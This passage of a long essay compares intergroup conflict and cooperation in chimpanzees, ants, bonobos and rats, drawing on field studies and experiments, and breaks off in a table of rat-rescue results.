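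The split may also be linked to the earlier wars. Sciency Thoughts mentions the idea that Ngogo's conquest of new land in 2009 weakened the community's cohesion by reducing the threat from neighbours. This fits the experiment by Brooks and colleagues, in which captive chimpanzees drew together when they heard strangers. But the split came six years after the conquest, and a photograph taken shortly before the split shows chimpanzees who later became enemies embracing before they confront outsiders.

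Oxford's Department of Statistics, one of whose professors worked on the analysis, says it is unclear how much each of these factors contributed. Sandel and colleagues favour what they call the relational dynamics hypothesis, that shifts in the ties between individuals can change who belongs to a group and lead to collective violence. Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 study of killings across chimpanzee sites, accepts that relationships shifted but asks what made them shift. The hypothesis describes how the split unfolded better than it explains why it began.

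### The earlier split at Gombe

Researchers had seen a chimpanzee community divide only once before, at Gombe in the early 1970s. Over about four years, males from the Kasekela group killed all six adult males and one adult female of the Kahama group, their former companions. Jane Goodall, who led the research there, called the conflict the Four-Year War. Her team did not watch the chimpanzees constantly, so they had to infer many of the events.

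People have doubted this case because Goodall's team fed the chimpanzees. *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* records that the chimpanzees received bananas at a feeding station from 1963 to 2000. Critics suggested that there had always been two communities, which tolerated each other only at the feeding station. To test this, Joseph Feldblum, Anne Pusey and colleagues used Goodall's notes to work out which of 19 males tended to arrive at the station together. According to Duke University's *How Infighting Turns Toxic for Chimpanzees* (2018), the males mixed freely from 1967 to 1970, northern and southern males met less often by 1971, and by 1972 each male socialised almost entirely with his own side. The researchers think a struggle between the new top-ranking male, Humphrey, and two southern rivals probably triggered the split, and that a shortage of females ready to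 mate made it worse.

The early mixing at Gombe suggests that the two communities had not always been separate. It can't show how the males would have behaved without bananas, because the feeding continued throughout and the researchers judged friendships by arrivals at the feeding station. Nobody ever fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo, so a community can split and turn to killing without feeding, though feeding may have contributed at Gombe. People did affect the Ngogo chimpanzees by causing the 2017 epidemic, according to Mongabay, but the clusters had already been separating for more than a year.

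In both splits, males formed cliques, a new male took the top rank, and males who had connected the two sides died. But researchers have not counted how many communities went through the same changes and stayed together, so they can't yet tell whether these changes caused the splits. More cases will come slowly. Genetic evidence suggests that a chimpanzee community splits about once every 500 years, so researchers who followed ten communities for fifty years would expect to see one split.

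### The smaller group's advantage

In 2018 the Central group had 30 males over 12 and the Western group had 10, yet the Western group carried out every lethal attack that observers saw. The earlier comparisons across sites would suggest the opposite.

The individual attacks are less surprising. Five males attacked Errol. In 2019 a Western patrol of about 13 adults found a Central male called Basie, and ten of them attacked him. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis concerns the odds in a particular encounter, and in these the odds overwhelmingly favoured the attackers. It does not explain why the Central males, who outnumbered the Western males three to one, did not attack them in the same way.

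Sandel thinks that the Western group's early cohesion gave it the advantage. Three males at its core had stayed together for years, even when they changed clusters. Ten males travelling together outnumber a party of six, even if the six have two dozen allies elsewhere in the forest. The patrol that killed Basie had more members than there were males over 12 in the Western group the year before, so most of the males had probably taken part, along with some females. Cohesion is a plausible explanation, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing who won. Wilson suggests that differences in the males' ages and kinship could also have affected how alliances formed.

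The Western bonds appear to have formed before the fighting with the Central group began, so the fighting can't have created them. This counts against Sumner's view that war outside a group produces peace inside it, but doesn't refute it, because the Western males had also been confronting other communities together for years.

### Conflict without ethnicity or ideology

Sandel argues in UT Austin's statement that if changing relationships alone can lead chimpanzees to lethal conflict, ethnic and ideological markers in humans "might be secondary to something more basic". He thinks friendships across group lines and small everyday reconciliations may do more for peace than efforts to bridge cultural differences.

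Chimpanzee raids on neighbouring groups had already shown that lethal conflict between groups doesn't require language, ethnicity or ideology, since chimpanzees have none of them. Wilson points out that lions, wolves and ants also fight without ideologies. The Ngogo split shows that a new boundary can form without such markers, between animals who know each other well.

The markers may still be a primary cause of human wars, even if conflict can happen without them. Most human societies are too large to rest on personal ties alone, and a shared language or religion is one way for strangers to recognise each other as members. Some human evidence does support Sandel's view. Duke University cites an analysis of splits in nearly 50 societies, which found that internal political conflict often came first. But that analysis was about how societies divide, and one chimpanzee community can't settle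 what drives human wars.

The popular name for the case, "civil war", makes the comparison seem closer than it is. Sandel cautioned against the phrase in his university's statement, although he used it with Scientific American. In Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, he said the phrase has a specific meaning for humans and chimpanzees don't have nations, but it does convey that the combatants know each other. Wilson objects that in a civil war at least one side is trying to keep the society united, and he prefers to call the Ngogo case a group fission followed by fighting.

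### Former companions as outsiders

The Western males attacked Central males they had fed, groomed and patrolled with for years. Sandel and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees' sense of who belongs to their group goes beyond familiarity, and that they can update it. Old grudges between particular males might explain some of the attacks, but they can't explain the killing of infants, most of whom were born after the clusters began to separate.

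The clusters spent about three years withdrawing from each other, and the friendships between them had largely lapsed before the killing started. Negrey thinks that sharing space is closely tied to group identity in chimpanzees, and that animals who stop meeting may stop treating each other as members of the same group. In the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026), he says he was shocked that decades of friendly contact, in some cases, did not prevent a killing.

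Basie had grown up with the chimpanzees who killed him. After the attack, a 53-year-old male called BF helped him walk back towards the middle of the Central territory and stayed beside him overnight. The two had been close for more than a decade, and both ended up in the Central group, though BF had been the last male to move between the groups. Basie's years with the Western males did not protect him, because by 2019 they belonged to another group.

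## Ant colonies at war

The chimpanzees who fought at Ngogo all knew each other, but ants can't rely on personal acquaintance. They tell companions from strangers mainly by smell, so a colony can be far larger than any chimpanzee community and still fight as a unit. A mature colony of African weaver ants can have more than 500,000 workers, according to Hölldobler and Lumsden's *Territorial Strategies in Ants* (1980).

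When a worker of certain ant species in Borneo meets an enemy, she squeezes her own body until it bursts and releases a toxic yellow glue. *Ants Humans and the Lessons of War* (2025) adds that the intruder dies before it can run home and report where the nest is. Nobody has shown this kind of sacrifice in chimpanzees. The ants are a strong counterexample to Lemoine and colleagues, who doubt that any non-human animal sacrifices itself in conflicts between groups.

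### How an ant recognises a stranger

A waxy layer of hydrocarbons, compounds of carbon and hydrogen, covers an ant's body and keeps it from drying out. Ants tell nestmates from outsiders mainly by the mixture of these compounds, which differs between colonies. *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems* explains that because the compounds hardly evaporate, an ant generally has to touch another ant with her antennae, or come very close, to detect them.

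Biologists call the mixture of hydrocarbons on an ant's body its label. Ants in one colony differ in their genes and surroundings, so their labels would differ too, but they even out the differences by grooming each other and passing food from mouth to mouth. Bos, Grinsted and Holman (2011) found in *Wax On, Wax Off* that nest soil also transfers hydrocarbons between ants and affects which ants they accept.

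Each ant compares the labels she meets with a learned memory of acceptable ones, called the template. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* treats each hydrocarbon as an axis on a graph and every mixture as a point. With only two hydrocarbons, a template might lie at (5, 3). An ant that attacks anyone more than two units from her template would accept a nestmate at (5, 4), one unit away, and attack a stranger at (8, 7), five units away. Real ants carry many more compounds, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable mixtures need not be a circle.

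Experiments support this account. Researchers studying the desert ant *Cataglyphis niger* applied hydrocarbons from a gland to one of a pair of ants, which changed how the other ant treated her. *Experimental modulation of external microbiome affects nestmate recognition in harvester ants* cites this result and reports its own finding that altering the microbes on an ant's body also affects recognition. Ants may therefore use more than hydrocarbons to recognise nestmates.

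Ants can also learn new labels. Neupert, Hornung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Distinct Chemical Labels of Nestmates in Ants*, divided a colony of Florida carpenter ants into sub-colonies and gave some of them one or two hydrocarbons that the original colony lacked. Workers came to accept the new mixture and still accepted the old one. But workers used to both added compounds attacked ants that carried only one. The ants seem to remember several complete mixtures, and a missing compound can mark an ant as a stranger, just as an extra one can.

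Any threshold for attack produces mistakes. An ant that reacts to slight differences will sometimes attack a nestmate whose odour has drifted, and one that tolerates large differences will sometimes let in a robber. Because every ant has her own template and threshold, an intruder who gets past one worker may still be caught by the next. If each worker has a 30% chance of detecting her, she has only a 17% chance of getting past five. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a nestmate ran a 1% risk of attack at every meeting, she would have a 63% chance of being attacked at least once in a hundred meetings. A crowded colony can therefore rely on workers who often miss intruders, but only if those workers almost never attack nestmates.

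### Why a worker's death can pay

Ant workers are female and usually sterile, so they pass on their genes through the young queens and males that the colony raises. Ant genetics makes full sisters unusually similar. A male develops from an unfertilised egg and has a single set of chromosomes, which he passes complete to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share everything they got from their father and, on average, half of what they got from their mother:

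r = (½ × 1) + (½ × ½) = ¾

If the queen mates with several males, some of her daughters are only half-sisters, with a relatedness of ¼. When *k* males father equal shares of the daughters, average relatedness is ¼ + 1/(2*k*), which is ½ with two fathers and 0.3 with ten. Hölldobler, Grillenberger and Gadau (2011), in *Queen number and raiding behavior in the ant genus Myrmecocystus*, found that most of the honeypot ant colonies they sampled were consistent with having one queen who had mated once. In one species, however, ten of 27 colonies had workers by more than one father, and in another, four of 14 had more than one queen.

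A female's relatedness to her own offspring is ½, so by Hamilton's rule a worker gains if she gives up one of them for one extra full sister. In a colony with ten fathers, her average relatedness to a sister is only 0.3, so the same exchange is a loss. Her relatedness to a brother is only ¼. If she helps to raise equal numbers of full sisters and brothers, the average is ½, and she does no better than by raising her own offspring. Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, worked out the consequences of this difference between sisters and brothers. High relatedness between sisters cannot explain sterile workers unless the colony also raises more sisters than brothers, or something else makes helping more productive than breeding.

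A sterile worker has no offspring to lose by dying, so the only loss is the work she would have done for the colony. Suppose that work would let the colony raise an average of 0.01 more new queens, and that her death in battle would save enough food to raise 0.03 more. Weighted by relatedness, the net gain of 0.02 becomes 0.015 if the new queens are her full sisters and 0.006 if average relatedness is 0.3. Multiple mating by the queen lowers relatedness and so shrinks the gain, but it doesn't turn the gain into a loss, so selection favours the worker's death in both cases.

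Hölldobler and Lumsden likewise call a worker's death a debit of energy and labour, which the land or security she wins may more than offset. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 10* describes a worker killed in action as a loss of the energy the colony used to rear her. Some species seem to use less energy on each worker. The University of Hong Kong's *Ant societies developed by exchanging personal protection for shared strength* describes a December 2025 study which found that certain ants give each worker less armour and produce more workers.

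### Tournaments and raids

Losing even easily replaced workers harms a colony, and some ants compete for food in a way that kills very few of them. Honeypot ants live in dry parts of North America and are named for workers that store liquid food in their swollen abdomens. Hölldobler's 1976 paper *Tournaments and slavery in a desert ant* described how colonies of the honeypot ant *Myrmecocystus mimicus* meet in tournaments, in which hundreds of workers display at each other and hardly any fight.

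In a tournament, the ants walk as if on stilts, with heads and abdomens raised. Two opponents face each other and then turn side-on. Each drums her antennae on the other's abdomen and kicks until one, usually the smaller, gives way. If the two turn out to be nestmates, they part within a second or two. Meanwhile, scouts run home and bring back a hundred workers or more. *Ritualized Combat and Intercolony Communication in Ants* (Lumsden and Hölldobler, 1983) connects the ants' restraint in fighting with their diet. Much of their food is termites, which turn up in unpredictable places, so a fixed border would be of little use and neighbouring colonies keep running into each other. If every meeting became a battle, both colonies would lose workers constantly.

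The restraint ends when one colony is much weaker. The tournament shifts towards the weaker colony's nest, and the stronger colony may then raid it. The raiders kill the queen or drive her off and carry away larvae, pupae and newly emerged workers. They eat some of the captives, but many join the raiders' workforce. Hölldobler described this as the first recorded case of ants enslaving members of their own species.

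To behave like this, the ants need some way of judging which side is stronger. Lumsden and Hölldobler proposed that each worker might keep a rough tally of the nestmates and opponents she meets. If *p* is one colony's share of the ants present, the number of meetings she needs is about

*M* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *e* is the error she can tolerate and 1.96 gives her a 95% chance of staying within it. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, she needs about 96 meetings if the sides are equal but only 35 if one side has nine tenths of the ants. This fits what happens in the field, where evenly matched tournaments can last for days and unequal ones escalate quickly. It doesn't prove that ants count. They could also judge from the size of their opponents, since mature colonies send larger workers, or from how many opponents stand about with nobody to face. Lumsden and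 Hölldobler could not tell these possibilities apart.

Chimpanzee parties also attack only when they have a large advantage. But honeypot ants sometimes raid without holding a tournament first. Hölldobler and colleagues watched 17 complete raids of this kind. They also buried 20 small artificial nests around four mature colonies, which raided nine of them within 18 days. In the raids the researchers saw from the beginning, a few workers inspected the nest entrance, then one or more laid a chemical trail home and led back a swarm.

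Genetic tests confirmed that some workers in the raiding colonies came from captured brood. A captured pupa emerges among the raiders, presumably picks up their odour and learns it as her own, and then works for the colony that destroyed her mother's. Kinship explains why ants evolved to help nestmates, but the individual ant responds to odour. She therefore helps strangers' offspring if they smell like her colony, and she would probably attack her own sisters if they had grown up elsewhere.

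A weaker colony has other ways to survive. *Ants Humans and the Lessons of War* describes an ant in Ecuador that seals its nest entrance with pebbles when a stronger enemy attacks. According to the same essay, small raids can be as deadly as battles, because a colony raided year after year may eventually die out.

### Fixed borders and mass attacks

African weaver ants live on more dependable food and defend permanent territories with lethal force. Each colony spreads hundreds of leaf nests through the treetops, and territories at one site in Kenya covered up to about 1,600 square metres and 17 large trees. Hölldobler and Lumsden mapped the borders by moving groups of 20 workers from tree to tree. Residents hardly reacted to workers from their own colony. When the workers came from a neighbouring colony, residents ran to the nearest nests, laid trails and jerked their bodies in front of nestmates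 to summon them. Half an hour later, well over a hundred defenders had often gathered, and they stayed long after the last intruder was dead. Neighbouring colonies left narrow strips between their territories unused.

A simple model shows why a colony can benefit from holding a large territory this way. Weaver ants live throughout their territory, so they meet intruders at its edge. In a circular territory, the food supply grows with the area, while the food needed for defence grows with the length of the border. Suppose each square metre yields one unit of food and defending each metre of border uses five. With a radius of 10 metres, the colony gathers about 314 units and uses them all on defence. With a radius of 20 metres, it gathers about 1,257 units and uses about 628. Hölldobler and Lumsden expected further growth to stop benefiting the colony when its one queen could no longer lay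 enough eggs to use the extra food.

### Supercolonies

Some invasive ants have escaped that limit. Each of their nests has many queens, and neighbouring nests exchange workers, queens and brood. *The underdog invader* defines a supercolony as the whole area in which workers from different nests show no aggression towards each other. The largest belong to the Argentine ant, which people have carried from South America to much of the world. Its main supercolony in Europe stretches more than 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of Portugal, Spain and France, according to *Pathogen evasion of social immunity*.

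In *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002), Giraud, Pedersen and Keller tested ants along the coasts of southern Europe and found two supercolonies. Workers from different supercolonies always fought, while workers from the same one never did, however far apart their nests were and even if their genes differed considerably. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant* reports that the dominant Argentine ant populations of Europe, California and Japan don't attack each other either. They have similar hydrocarbons and probably descend from a single introduction.

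Differences in odour predict which ants will fight. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* found that ants from different South African nests rarely fought, except that every pairing with ants from a nest at Elim turned aggressive. The Elim ants were chemically unlike all the others. At the boundaries between supercolonies, workers attack foreign males and queens as well as foreign workers. This limits mating between supercolonies, which helps keep them genetically distinct and so helps preserve the differences that trigger the attacks.

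Biologists disagree about how peace within supercolonies arose. One explanation is that a few founding ants brought little genetic variety with them, so their descendants all smelled alike. Giraud and colleagues doubted this because the European ants had lost only a little variety in other genes. They suggested that selection had removed the variety in recognition cues after the ants arrived. Ants that couldn't detect differences between nests would have stopped fighting their neighbours and so lost fewer workers. *Inferring polydomy*, a review of how biologists identify colony boundaries, also attributes the formation of supercolonies to a loss of variety in these cues.

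On either account, Argentine ants stopped detecting a difference between themselves and ants from distant nests. They did not become tolerant of outsiders, and they still attack ants in which they detect a difference. The area in which they live peacefully became enormous, but they are no less hostile at its border. Most nests are far from any rival supercolony and remain peaceful, which counts against Sumner's claim that peace inside a group depends on war outside it. The ants in these nests do still have some enemies, because they compete with other species.

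Supercolonies are also hard to explain by kinship. Giraud and colleagues point out that nestmates in a supercolony are on average no more alike genetically than random members of it, so their relatedness is effectively zero and, under Hamilton's rule, selection can't favour helping. The helping may have evolved earlier, in smaller colonies of relatives, and persisted because too few generations have passed for it to disappear. Alternatively, if relatedness is measured against the whole species, including rival supercolonies, members of one supercolony do count as related, and selection between supercolonies could favour helping. But with so few supercolonies competing, this selection would work very slowly.

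### Numbers against strength

Ants rely heavily on numbers, and biologists have used a theory of human warfare to work out how much of an advantage numbers give. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published two laws of combat in 1916. Both can be applied to a battle between armies of 1,000 and 600 equally good fighters that lasts until one army is dead.

The linear law applies when combat consists of one-to-one duels. Surplus fighters wait their turn and both sides lose equal numbers on average, so an army of 1,000 that wipes out an army of 600 has about 400 survivors.

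The square law applies when everyone can attack at once and several fighters can concentrate on one opponent. If *m* and *n* are the numbers still alive in the two armies, and *a* is the rate at which each fighter kills, then

d*m*/d*t* = −*an* and d*n*/d*t* = −*am*

At the start, the smaller army loses 1,000 fighters for every 600 it kills, and it kills more slowly as it shrinks. Throughout the battle *m*² − *n*² stays the same, so the larger army ends with √(1,000² − 600²) = √640,000 = 800 survivors. It loses 200 fighters, whereas it would have lost 600 in duels. To match the larger army, the smaller army's fighters would need to be about 1.7 times as good under the linear law and 2.8 times as good under the square law.

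Biologists have used the square law to explain why army ants can overwhelm larger prey with masses of small workers, and why invasive ants tend to be smaller than their non-invasive relatives. But Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, gave reasons to doubt that the law fits animals. Lanchester was thinking of guns, which kill opponents but don't stop bullets. Ants fight by grappling, so the size and strength that help an ant kill also protect her. Space around a single opponent is also limited, so a tenth attacker adds less than a second.

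Plowes and Adams tested the theory in *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law* (2005). They set groups of fire ants against each other in different ratios and counted the deaths. The losses didn't fit the square law, and a group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its size. The test covered only one species, and *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (2022) still described the models as not thoroughly tested. If the result holds more widely, outnumbering the enemy doesn't greatly reduce an ant colony's losses. Chimpanzees can hold down a lone victim and kill it at little risk to themselves, but a winning ant colony may lose nearly one ant for every ant it kills, which would be worthwhile only if its fighters were expendable.

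Terrain also affects which side wins. A large force can't easily surround a small one in tunnels or among debris, so strong fighters should do better there. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested this in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, first with simulated battles and then with live ants. They describe both tests in *Ant warfare* (2023). In the simulations, run in the video game *Age of Empires II*, a few strong knights could defeat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground, and nine knights could defeat up to 70 where water barriers broke up the ground.

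In the live battles, Lymbery and colleagues put 20 Australian meat ants against up to 200 Argentine ants. Meat ants are large and always beat Argentine ants one on one. Some battles took place in bare plastic boxes and others in boxes with strips of wood glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the boxes with strips. The experiment confirms that obstacles help strong fighters against a crowd, but it doesn't confirm that deaths in the open follow the square law exactly. It also used two species with very different workers, whereas the fire ants fought their own kind. The researchers think the effect may help explain why small invasive ants do well on ground that people have cleared.

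### Rescue and wound care

Even a colony that can spare workers may benefit from saving them, if rescue takes fewer resources than raising replacements. The best-known example is the termite-hunting Matabele ants of Africa. After raiding a termite nest, they carry home nestmates that termite soldiers have injured. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue in ants, summarises 2017 work by Frank and colleagues. A colony saved 9 to 15 workers a day this way, which is a worthwhile number because Matabele colonies are small and have a low birth rate. When the researchers made injured ants walk home alone, 32% died, mostly because spiders caught them, compared with 10% of healthy ants made to do the same.

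Matabele ants continue to care for injured nestmates in the nest. *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society* reports that they treat infected wounds with antimicrobial secretions from a gland, which cuts deaths among infected ants by 90%. Infection changes the hydrocarbons on the injured ant's body, which is probably how her nestmates detect it. Ants may therefore use the same class of chemicals to recognize both strangers to attack and infected nestmates to treat.

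Matabele ants get these injuries while hunting termites, not while fighting other colonies. Their rescues show how much care an ant colony can give its own members, but they are not evidence that this care evolved together with hostility to other ants.

Florida carpenter ants defend their nests against rival colonies, but they lack the gland that Matabele ants use to treat wounds. *Feeding ecology and behavioral adaptations shape injury patterns in central European ants*, a survey of ant injuries, mentions that some carpenter ants amputate nestmates' legs. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society* (2024), Frank and colleagues injured workers' legs. When the wound was in the upper leg, nestmates bit the leg off at its base, and the injured ants survived more often. When it was lower down, nestmates cleaned the wound and left the leg on. Survival did not improve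 when the researchers amputated legs with infected lower wounds, so the ants' choice of treatment suited the injury.

### What an ant's behaviour says about motive

Rescue can count as altruism in the biological sense. Researchers have found it in 25 ant species, and *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* explains it by the relatedness of rescuer and victim. *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help* describes ants that risk being seized themselves when they dig out nestmates caught by antlions, insect larvae that trap prey in sand pits.

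Rescuing a nestmate doesn't show that an ant wants to help, and much of the evidence points to simple triggers. Two compounds from a gland in the head may be enough to make a Matabele ant carry a nestmate home, and an ant responding to them need not know that her nestmate is in trouble. The signal differs between species, since *Increased Risk Proneness or Social Withdrawal?* reports that secretions from the same gland don't prompt rescue in the ant *Formica cinerea*.

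Other rescues are harder to explain as a fixed response. *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* describes an experiment in which researchers tied ants down with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Nestmates dug away the sand until they exposed the thread, then bit it. A chemical call for help could set off digging, but an ant could not learn from it what was holding the victim. The rescuers did not help ants from another colony or a nestmate that the researchers had chilled until she stopped moving.

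The experiment shows that a rescuer can find the cause of a problem and that she limits her help to active members of her own colony. It doesn't show whether she feels anything for them. Her attacks on strangers don't show that she hates them either, because a worker can kill an ant with the wrong odour without feeling hatred.

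## Bonobos and rats: help that crosses group lines

When two groups of bonobos meet, they often feed and travel together instead of fighting. Rats will free a trapped stranger, and experimenters can change which strangers a rat will free by changing which rats it lives with.

### When bonobo groups meet

Researchers at Kokolopori, a reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo, followed two groups of wild bonobos for two years and recorded 95 encounters between groups. Moya (2023) reports that some ended within an hour and others lasted for days or even weeks.

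Samuni, Langergraber and Surbeck (2022) found in *Characterization of Pan social systems reveals in-group/out-group distinction and out-group tolerance* that bonobos distinguish their in-group from the out-group and tolerate outsiders. This is evidence that bonobos who spend weeks together can still belong to separate groups.

*Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023) examined how often bonobos help members of other groups. About 10% of grooming took place between members of different groups, as did 16% of alliances against another bonobo and 6% of food sharing, according to Science News Explores' *Bonobos cooperate across social groups*. Most help stayed within the group, but these figures alone can't show how strongly bonobos favour their own group, because they also spend more time with it.

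Family ties explain little of this. According to Bakic-Pawlak and Wigby, only 6% of the bonobos in the study were second-degree relatives (such as half-siblings) or closer. Direct repayment doesn't explain much either, since only 4 of the 28 pairs that shared food across groups did so in both directions. A bonobo might still be repaid in grooming, or years later. Samuni and Surbeck also found that bonobos that cooperated more within their own group tended to cooperate with similarly cooperative members of the other group. If generous animals seek each other out, a generous animal can benefit by getting better partners, even if no particular gift is returned.

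Bonobos form alliances across group lines more as individuals than as groups, unlike the allies in human wars. *Inter-group alliance dynamics in Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops aduncus)* explains that a few bonobos from two groups usually join forces against another bonobo from one of those groups, so some of the attackers side with outsiders against a member of their own group. Male dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, by contrast, form alliances that combine against other alliances.

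There is less evidence from other sites, but it is similar. Fruth and Hohmann (2018), in *Food Sharing across Borders*, reported the first known case of two wild bonobo communities sharing meat, at LuiKotale, another Congolese site. A male who had an antelope gave up some of the meat to females from his own group and the neighbouring one. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that bonobos have also adopted outsiders' young. But bonobo and chimpanzee populations both vary a great deal, and *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the evidence that bonobos are more tolerant than chimpanzees as mixed.

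### Sharing food with strangers

It is hard to tell whether a wild bonobo shares willingly or gives in to pressure. Tan and Hare (2013) removed that pressure in *Bonobos Share with Strangers*, a study of 15 orphaned bonobos at a sanctuary in Kinshasa. In the first experiment, a bonobo entered a room with a pile of food before its morning meal. A female from its own group waited behind one locked door, and a female from another group waited behind a second. The bonobo could eat everything alone or pull out a wooden peg to let one of the females in.

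Twelve of the 14 bonobos in this experiment opened a door at least once while there was still food to share, and they did so in 51 of 70 trials. Nine of them let the stranger in first more often, while three more often started with the group-mate. The preference for strangers was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a second experiment supported it. In that experiment one side room was empty, and the bonobos opened the occupied room more often than the empty one only if the occupant was a stranger.

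No bonobo attacked another in the first experiment. A stranger who had been let in often then released the third bonobo, who was also a stranger to her. In doing so she chose to be outnumbered by outsiders, which a wild chimpanzee would avoid.

The bonobos may have given up food to get new company. In 20 of the 51 trials, the first bonobo let in had genital contact with the one that opened the door, and this happened only between strangers. Tan and Hare therefore ran two more experiments in which the animals stayed in separate rooms and could do little more than touch through the mesh.

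In the third experiment, a bonobo could pull a rope to open a door and let another bonobo reach some food. The bonobo with the rope couldn't get the food itself and had a new toy to play with instead. The bonobos pulled the rope in 40% of trials when a stranger could benefit, compared with 12% when the stranger was in a different room and couldn't benefit. With group-mates, they pulled it in 54% and 24% of trials. The fourth experiment used the same doors, but the bonobo with the rope could reach the food, so helping meant giving some of it away. None of the seven bonobos helped a group-mate or a stranger.

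Bonobos therefore seem willing to help outsiders without reward when it takes little effort, but they give up food only if they get company in return. Tan and Hare interpret the third experiment as evidence of concern for the other animal's welfare. If they are right, the concern is mild and extends about equally to strangers and group-mates. The sanctuary may also have made tolerance easier. The animals had no wild territory to lose, and most of the strangers had been able to see and hear each other through the fences, although they had never shared an enclosure.

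### How violent bonobos are

Bonobos often fight. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed individual male bonobos at Kokolopori and compared them with male chimpanzees at Gombe. Aggressive acts involving these males, from charges and chases to physical attacks, were 2.8 times as frequent in bonobos, and acts with physical contact were 3.0 times as frequent. Male bonobos seldom attacked females, who often outrank them, but often attacked each other. Aggression among male bonobos also increases when groups meet.

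Male bonobos rarely attack together. Only 1% of the aggressive acts by the observed bonobos involved a coalition of males, compared with 13% for the chimpanzees. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that this may explain why male chimpanzees fight each other less than male bonobos do. A male chimpanzee has more to lose by starting a fight, because he may face his opponent's allies and because he needs the other males of his community to help defend its territory.

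This is close to Sumner's claim that war outside a group promotes peace within it. Male chimpanzees raid neighbouring groups but are less aggressive within their own than male bonobos, who tolerate their neighbours. But the comparison covers only one site for each species, and the two differ in many other ways. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* used records from 22 groups and found no clear difference in the overall rate of aggression. If chimpanzees don't generally fight less within their groups than bonobos do, Sumner's claim loses this support.

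Bonobos can also be dangerous. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues, 2025) describes females attacking a male of their own group. According to Live Science's *A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet*, five females bit and beat him for about half an hour, tore off an ear and disfigured his face. The researchers missed the beginning but suspect that he had tried to harm an infant. The attack is evidence against the idea that bonobos are gentle by nature, but because the victim was a group-mate, it is not evidence of hostility towards outsiders.

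Encounters between bonobo groups are not always safe either. In 2024 Mouginot and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a killing by bonobos. Two years later, Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) reported a deadly encounter between groups in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*. This is a single incident, whereas chimpanzees have repeatedly raided and killed at many sites, but older statements that meetings between bonobo groups never end in death are out of date.

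### Why they tolerate their neighbours

One explanation for the difference between chimpanzees and bonobos, suggested in *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, is how well a group can defend its food. Neighbouring bonobo groups have overlapping ranges. Driving neighbours away brings little benefit if a group can't keep them from the fruit it eats, or if there is enough for everyone.

Another explanation is female power. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* covers six wild communities, in which a typical group had 11 females and six males aged ten or over. Bakic-Pawlak and Wigby argue that female coalitions and sexual contact between groups support tolerance, and that less aggressive males get more chances to mate. They link this to the self-domestication hypothesis, the idea that selection against aggression made bonobos tamer than chimpanzees, much as breeding made dogs tamer than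 wolves.

The results from Kokolopori make a simple version of this hypothesis hard to accept. Males who made more physical attacks mated more with females near ovulation, and the two males who attacked most often fathered 80% of the offspring of males in the study. Selection may still have worked against particular kinds of aggression, such as coercing females or killing in groups, while favouring males who fought their rivals.

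Hormonal evidence also points to a difference between the two species. Oxytocin rises in Taï chimpanzees when they patrol or confront neighbours, but *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* found no link to bonobos' friendliness to outsiders. Bakic-Pawlak and Wigby think that serotonin, another chemical messenger, may matter more in bonobos. Bonobos apparently don't get on with their neighbours simply by extending the chimpanzee system to more animals.

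These explanations are compatible, and nobody can test them by giving one group of wild bonobos a different food supply or fewer females. The behaviour is better established than its causes. Bonobos, which are closely related to chimpanzees, can live in distinct groups and favour their own group in many things while still helping their neighbours. Group life among apes therefore does not make hostility to outsiders inevitable.

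### Which strangers a rat will free

Rats are easier to experiment on, because researchers can decide whom each animal meets from birth. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a male rat in an arena half a metre square. A clear plastic tube in the middle, just big enough for one rat, held a second male. Slits in the tube let the two rats see, smell and touch each other. The free rat could push the tube's door open from outside. If he hadn't done so within 40 minutes, an experimenter opened it halfway, and both rats stayed in the arena until the one-hour session ended.

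Each free rat had one session a day for 12 days. The researchers called him an "opener" if he opened the door at least three times, including on two consecutive days. All the free rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a white laboratory strain. The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawleys or Long-Evans rats, which are black and white.

| What the free rat had experienced | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
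| Lived with the trapped rat | Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with another Sprague-Dawley | Sprague-Dawley strangers | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with the trapped rat | Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had never met a Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans strangers | 4 of 16 |
| Had lived with one Long-Evans rat for about two weeks | Long-Evans strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up with Long-Evans rats | Long-Evans strangers | 5 of 8 |
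| Grew up with Long-Evans rats | Sprague-Dawley strangers | 1 of 8 |

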